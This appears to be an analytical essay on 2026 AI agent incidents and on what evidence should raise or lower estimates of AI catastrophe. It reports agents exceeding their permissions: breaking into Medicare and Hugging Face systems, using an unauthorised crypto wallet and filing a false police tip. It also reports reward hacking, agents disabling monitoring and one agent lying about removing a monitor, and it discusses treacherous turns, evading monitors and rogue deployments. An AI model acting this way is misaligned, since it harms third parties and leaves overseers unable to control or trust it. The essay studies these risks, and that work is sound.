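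OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases. By mid-October it listed 19, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, and the model then went ahead. In the latest case, from 6 October, a model OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports.

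The 19 cases are a small selection. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may turn out to be trivial.

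One of the organisations affected was Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare system. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into its statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had logged the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the email (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). His government now plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

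In October, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch this kind of conduct. On 3 October, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. Another agent removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user it had not (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). OpenAI did not count these among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

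Anthropic's models have misbehaved on real websites too. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip from a made-up witness. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's report of 9 October describes other cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The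 company called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Four earlier incidents at Anthropic were worse. Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left the exercises connected, and the models attacked real companies. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

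None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, and the damage was small compared with a single year's fraud losses, but their causes are relevant to loss of control.

### How the companies explain the incidents

OpenAI gives four causes for the Hugging Face break-in: cheating to get a better score, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and days of hacking earned them no extra points. They kept going because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

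Training may have taught the models to cheat. OpenAI found that a training run behind the model mainly responsible rewarded complex cheating, which became more common as the run went on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, describes how this happens: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway."

In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real companies because it thought they were part of a simulation, which matched Claude's written reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased, and it had to withdraw the explanation. Claude had plenty of evidence that the internet was real and tended to read it in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged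 possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable.

OpenAI suggests that the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the model tried too hard to finish a job, but says it has no "satisfying explanation" for them.

### Repaired faults or warning shots?

A long list of faults may be a good sign, because healthy safety processes, such as aviation's, produce one. Most of the 2026 incidents happened inside the companies, on models with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI found that agents in the hacking test were over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. After the break-in, the company paused some training, isolated its test systems better and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It says that its current monitors would have raised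 the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic now blocks escape attempts as they happen, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Ordinary use also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to find another's misconduct from users' responses to it. This method works well when users can see that something is wrong, but it would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because the agent's victim was not its user.

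On the other reading, the incidents are warnings. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks, and to do so they acquired access, evaded restrictions and sometimes disabled oversight. Such steps are useful for almost any goal, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. When an OpenAI model got around its restrictions earlier in the year, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for pausing and for disclosing what happened, but saw "early forms of instrumental convergence" that better monitoring would not fix.

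*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to take little comfort from the small damage so far. It analyses an AI that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. The objective is only an approximation, because the AI's designers cannot write down everything they care about. A weak system does little harm with a flawed objective. For instance, an agent that changed a power company's software at random would rarely get a change accepted. A very capable system can find extreme outcomes that score well but that its designers would hate. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, and that limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this while keeping much of the benefit.

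The proof shows that mild cheating now is compatible with catastrophe later, but not that catastrophe is likely. It assumes that the objective never changes and that the system finds the best possible way to pursue it. But developers revise their objectives after each incident, and researchers disagree about whether trained models pursue outcomes so single-mindedly.

### What each reading predicts

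The total number of incidents will probably rise on either reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents do a million hours of work this year and cause 20 incidents. Next year they do 10 million hours and cause half as many incidents per hour. The total rises to 100, although the agents have become twice as reliable. If the average incident also does three times as much damage, the harm per hour rises by half. A useful forecast therefore has to estimate the incident rate and the damage per incident separately.

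| As models become more capable | If these are ordinary faults | If these are warning shots |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per hour of work | Fall, including on hard tasks | Fall for known kinds, but not on tasks that tempt models to cheat |
| New kinds of incident | Become rarer | Keep appearing |
| Damage from the worst incident | Stays limited | Grows |
| Recorded incidents in the long run | Stay low because models behave well | May fall because models hide misconduct |

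The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated. That is real progress, though 30 percent is still high. Newer models have not always behaved better than older ones, since Mythos 5 did worse than every other model Anthropic tested, some of which were older.

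OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication both rose during a training run. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not rise during training, and that adding more alignment training reduced it. These are different behaviours, so the findings may both be right. Together they suggest that the effect of training depends on what it rewards.

New kinds of incident kept appearing throughout 2026, as the warning-shot reading predicts. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no hint of misconduct this severe, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. One of its research models stopped an attack once it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran that moment, so it may have stopped only by luck.

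I think both readings are partly true. The companies are fixing faults, but those faults involve pursuing a task past its limits, which is a small version of the danger pessimists describe. The two sides disagree about whether the repairs will keep up.

### The treacherous turn

All these models got caught. Bostrom's treacherous turn is about one that would not be.

A model that behaves well only while its developers can correct it produces the same record during that time as a model that shares their aims. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so no amount of such good conduct can distinguish the two.

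A clean record in deployment is some evidence against a hidden aim, unless the model could hide it perfectly. If a model gave itself away in one conversation in 10,000, its chance of getting through a million conversations without a slip would be practically zero (0.9999^1,000,000). If it slipped once in 10 million conversations, its chance would be 90 percent. Having a billion users is therefore good protection against clumsy deceivers, as long as someone recognises the slip, but not against skilled ones.

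The incidents of 2026 don't look like the work of a skilled deceiver. A model hiding its intentions until it could act on them would gain nothing by sending a false tip to the police. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote out their plans, and sometimes their moral doubts, in plain English, and a few refused to take part. This is decent evidence that those models had no long-term scheme. It is much weaker evidence about later models, which could get better at hiding their intentions before their behavior improves.

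### What a hidden plan would require

A treacherous turn requires a model that has a bad aim and can recognise tests. The aim must also last beyond the task at hand, and the model must keep its plan hidden across many separate conversations. Optimists can fairly say that nobody should assume a model meets all these conditions without evidence.

The models showed little sign of lasting aims. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four incidents. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because some agents stopped their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords that might be useful to the group. But the group was badly organised, and its members got in one another's way.

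Models pay attention to who is judging them. The agents at Hugging Face studied the grader but misunderstood it. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, it admitted possible harm more readily if they said no outside observer would see the answer.

The evidence on concealment has become more worrying. Claude did not try to hide what it had done in the four incidents, but the OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October lied about doing so. That month METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

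Long plans are harder to hide than single acts. If each step of a scheme has a 5 percent chance of being noticed, a 100-step scheme has a 0.6 percent chance of escaping notice (0.95^100), while a single act has a 95 percent chance. Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe, but its evidence was also stronger against long schemes than against one-off acts. This is less reassuring as people give agents more powerful permissions, because a single act can then do more damage.

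### Caring only about the score

A model could act against its developers without any hostility towards them, simply by pursuing a high score. Such a model would behave well whenever good behaviour scores well, which is most of the time, and would cheat whenever it could do so without penalty.

A model that cared about what its users want would earn the same score as one that cared only about its score, except where the grader and the users disagree. Much therefore depends on how often graders reward cheating. Given what OpenAI found in its own training, that is bad news in the short run, but it also gives developers a specific problem to fix.

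An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 suggests that a preference for high scores can lead to worse conduct, though such a preference is still far from a plan to seize power. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these. The model was experimental, so the result shows that learning to cheat can lead to deceit, but not that it has done so in models that people use.

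### Looking inside the model

If conduct cannot distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one that is waiting to act, investigators need to examine what happens inside the model. The easiest thing to examine is the reasoning that models write out before they act. This has revealed a lot, including most of what investigators know about the Hugging Face incident. But models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, and what they write can mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

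Interpretability researchers instead try to read the numerical activity inside the model, which could in principle reveal a belief or an aim that does not appear in its output. Anthropic tried this on the Mythos 5 transcript and found only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Anthropic found a similarly weak sign that the research model which broke off its attack had explained away evidence so that it could continue the task. For now, a reading that finds no hidden aim is modest evidence that there is none, and how strong it is depends on how often the same tool would detect a hidden aim if there were one.

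## Which observations would justify a lower estimate of catastrophe?

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by training some models to have a hidden aim and measuring how often the tool finds it. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of these planted aims and wrongly reports a hidden aim in 5 percent of models that have none. When the tool finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for a hidden aim is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence that the model doesn't have one. If the tool finds only 30 percent of the planted aims, the ratio is 0.74, and finding nothing is much weaker evidence.

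The same check applies to conversations, quiet years and laboratory trials, but the inference can also fail for reasons other than poor detection.

### A test with four parts

An observation justifies a lower estimate to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The dangerous hypothesis predicts something different from the safe one.
2. The harm had a real opportunity to occur.
3. People would have detected the harm.
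4. The result carries over to the systems that matter next.

If the safe hypothesis predicts no harm at all, the conditions combine into one formula for a clean result:

likelihood ratio = 1 − (harm × opportunity × detection × carry-over)

Here "opportunity" is the chance that an opportunity for harm arose, and "harm" is the chance that such an opportunity would lead to harm if the AI is dangerous. "Detection" is the chance of detection. "Carry-over" is the chance that the systems people have observed already have the danger if the next ones do.

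Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next models are dangerous. If she gives the four terms values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.42 and her estimate falls to 9 percent. If carry-over is instead 0.1, the ratio is 0.94 and her estimate falls only to 19 percent. Because the terms multiply, one very low value makes the evidence weak, however high the others are.

### Seven candidate observations

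| Observation | Risk it bears on | How much it should lower an estimate | Data in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another billion conversations | Accidents in ordinary use | Hardly at all | Plentiful |
| Another year without extinction | Extinction by any route | Hardly at all | Every year so far |
| A capable open-weight model circulates for years without a rise in attacks | Misuse | Moderately | 16 months for written help with virology; just beginning for advanced hacking |
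| Large uplift trials of the strongest models find no benefit | Misuse, mainly biological | A lot for the models tested, less for later ones | One large laboratory trial, with models from mid-2025 |
| Serious agent incidents per hour of work fall as ability rises | Accidents and loss of control | Moderately, if detection stays good | Partial figures from companies |
| Agents with real authority pass long outside audits | Accidents and loss of control | Considerably, for similar agents | A one-month pilot assessment at four companies |
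| Internal evidence shows that models have no hidden aims | Loss of control | Potentially the most | Early and weak |

A billion weekly users have another billion conversations every week. People who fear an engineered virus and people who don't both expect those conversations to produce no such virus, so the observation fails the first condition. Another year without extinction is slightly better evidence. Someone evenly divided between Evan Hubinger's forecast of about 1 percent a year and no risk would lower their confidence in the forecast from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

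An open-weight model gives attackers an opportunity, but it's hard to know what would have happened without it. Investigators could compare attacks that the model makes easier with attacks that it doesn't, such as stabbings. Better policing should reduce both kinds. If only the first kind rose after the model's release, the model would be the more likely cause. Investigators would have to choose the two kinds of attack before looking at the numbers for the comparison to be fair.

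Uplift trials can be designed to meet the first three conditions if they are large enough. The 2025 laboratory trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Assuming the usual 5 percent rate of false positives, its null result was 0.67 times as likely if AI doubled the odds as if AI had no effect (0.64/0.95). For a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, that ratio would have been 0.21. The best trial would include biology graduates as well as novices, and would test hands-on work with safeguards switched off. Even that trial would provide little evidence about a model released a year later, so researchers would have to repeat it for each generation.

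The rate of agent incidents is easy to misread, because a fall in recorded incidents may mean that agents have become better at hiding them. Testers can estimate the detection probability by planting known misconduct in the logs and counting how much of it the monitors catch. With invented figures:

| | Hours of work | Incidents found | Share that monitors catch | Corrected rate per million hours |
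|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1 million | 20 | 80% | 25 |
| Next year | 10 million | 60 | 30% | 20 |

The recorded rate falls by 70 percent, from 20 to 6 per million hours, but the corrected rate falls by only 20 percent. The rate also falls if a company gives its agents a lot of extra easy work, even though the agents are no safer, so the comparison needs a fixed set of hard tasks.

Companies have published some of this information, such as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for severe cases. METR (2025) planned to begin tracking unintended model behaviour systematically in 2026.

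### Auditing agents with real authority

An agent that can spend money, change important software or manage other agents for months has a real opportunity to do harm. If outside auditors could see everything it did and found no harmful behavior, that would be much better evidence for a lower estimate of catastrophe than the same number of hours of harmless chat.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the closest example so far, a pilot that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then considered whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

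It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. It also predicted that this protection would weaken substantially within months. The finding is reassuring about early 2026 mainly because the agents weren't yet capable enough, so it offers little reassurance about 2027.

The companies could not veto the report, but any company that had not yet approved the release of its private information could have left the pilot without METR telling the public. This makes a good result weaker evidence of safety, because if companies with alarming findings tend to leave, the published audits will look reassuring even if the industry is unsafe. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was hard to defend and had little bearing on its conclusions. It needs good relations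 with the companies to get access.

Internal evidence could justify a larger reduction than any other evidence in the table because, unlike an audit of behaviour, it could reveal whether an AI is waiting for a better opportunity. Its weakness is that an aim researchers plant in a test model may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training, so success in tests may not carry over.

### What should raise estimates

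The same test picks out bad signs. These would be the most informative:

- Investigators show that a group killed more than a hundred people and could not have done so without a model.
- A large trial finds that the strongest model greatly improves hands-on laboratory work by novices or biology graduates.
- Successful attacks rise soon after an open-weight model gains an ability that companies had kept behind safeguards.
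- Agents commit more serious incidents per hour as they become more capable, on the same tasks and with equally good monitoring.
- Auditors find that agents could set up copies of themselves that their developer could not shut down.
- A well-tested tool finds that a model in public use has a lasting aim that its developer did not intend.

Parts of this list have begun to come true. METR thinks agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, and an OpenAI agent lied about removing a monitor. Neither is as bad as the corresponding event on the list, but anyone who would have called them warning signs in 2023 should be somewhat more worried now.

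### What forecasters said would change their minds

The 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to name in advance the observations that would change estimates of catastrophe. Its worried and sceptical participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and made longer forecasts on four. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much learning its answer would change a person's estimate on average, so a question about an alarming event that almost nobody expects gets a low score.

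The median person in each group expected to learn nothing about the risk from the answers to six of the questions, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require developers to test models before release. Other events would have mattered a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. The table gives median forecasts, made when the worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent.

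| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
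| AI creates and deploys new AI by itself | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.21% |
| Testers find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would follow five researchers, including Paul Christiano. The sceptics would follow superforecasters if the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.4 percent to at least 5 percent. This may be sensible, since experts would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but it doesn't identify what evidence would persuade them.

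The question about copying and shutdown, which was meant to narrow the disagreement, would do so mainly if the answer were "no". In the typical pair, a "no" would have lowered the worried participant's estimate from 22.9 to 19.4 percent. A "yes" would have raised it to 30.5 percent and barely changed the sceptic's, widening the gap to about 30 points. METR's pilot did not produce a "yes", because the agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, but it makes a clear "no" by 2030 less likely, so the question may end up widening the disagreement.

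Some worried participants even said that a "yes" would reassure them, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time.

These forecasts are also unstable. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI caused two deadly events with a rising death toll, was 37 percent in the quick version of the question and 17 percent in the longer one. The same events would therefore have raised the group's estimate in one version and lowered it in the other. The sceptics' median in the longer version was 1.3 percent, so they would still have thought existential catastrophe unlikely after two such disasters.

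Careful interviews seem to produce better questions than popularity does. In its study of conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites with questions drawn from its own interviews. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. One of these is whether AI systems will take away many people's rights or property, for example by freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms like this, while AI experts preferred questions about advanced abilities and alignment.

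### Later panels

A few more years without a major disaster caused by AI should do little to change experts' minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, their figures imply only about a 16 percent chance of one by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), so they already expect the next few years to pass without one.

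The speed of progress changed the experts' estimates more. They put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Clear evidence of a lasting slowdown would therefore give these experts a better reason to lower their estimates than another year without a disaster would.

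Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent. The result counts against sceptics who expected slow progress, but it doesn't show that people worried about AI are right about the risk. Across the 38 resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

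The 2026 survey also shows why an observation needs a precise definition. The experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

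### What public figures are asking for

Public figures have been less exact than the forecasters, but we can infer from their arguments what kind of evidence they want. Gary Marcus could change his mind without any new incident if he saw a good enough account of how AI would kill everyone. A well-tested interpretability tool could provide the evidence of hidden aims that Matthew Barnett and his co-authors say is missing.

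Training has changed enough since 2023 that optimists who accept Byrnes's condition for dropping the "easy to control" argument need evidence from newer models.

If models cheated and deceived much less often on hard tasks, and auditors could show that the models weren't just hiding it better, Christiano would have to lower his estimate or explain why such misconduct is evidence for catastrophe but its decline isn't evidence against it.

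### How safety cases use experience

In several industries, companies must combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case before they may operate something dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI.

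A developer first describes the whole system, including its monitors and staff, and what it will be used for. The developer then lists unacceptable outcomes, such as someone stealing the model, and defends its assumptions about the setting. Next, it divides the system into parts and argues that each part is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes alone. Finally, it argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause them by acting together.

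Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not do so given the restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. Experience with a weak model provides little evidence about any argument below the first. For instance, the fact that a model can't escape its monitors doesn't show that it would choose to stay if it could escape.

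Their example of an acceptable risk is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during a deployment. By the rule of three, a developer relying on experience alone would need about 3,000 deployments of equally dangerous systems without a catastrophe to support that figure. A safety case can support it with fewer deployments by combining arguments. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 5 percent chance that such a model would try, and a 4 percent chance that an attempt would get past the controls. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

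Such a case could fail because a model that can fake good behaviour in tests may also be unusually good at getting past monitors. In this invented example, if its chance of getting past them were 50 percent instead of 4, the total risk would be 1.25 percent, more than twelve times the limit.

Operating experience is most useful for checking the assumptions in a safety case. For example, a developer might assume that its hacking tests are not connected to the internet. That assumption was false at Anthropic in 2026, and its models attacked real companies. One such incident can refute a step in the argument, while a month without one supports the step only slightly. Clymer and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep checking each case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. They also recommend that someone write an opposing "risk case", because the developer has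 an interest in the outcome.

Clymer and colleagues discuss two reasons why good behaviour in tests and early use may not last. Users may put the model in situations that testers never tried, or work much harder than testers did to defeat its safeguards. And an input that makes the model behave disastrously may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear among a billion users. To deal with these problems, a developer would have to show that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that people can find out whether it recognises its actions as harmful. Showing either would probably require fundamental advances in research.

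Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose to safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely entirely on the company's own report from August. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at the company's request.

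METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the danger of AI automating research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. An argument from inability depends on knowing what a model cannot do, so it weakens as measurement gets harder, even as the model's clean record grows longer.
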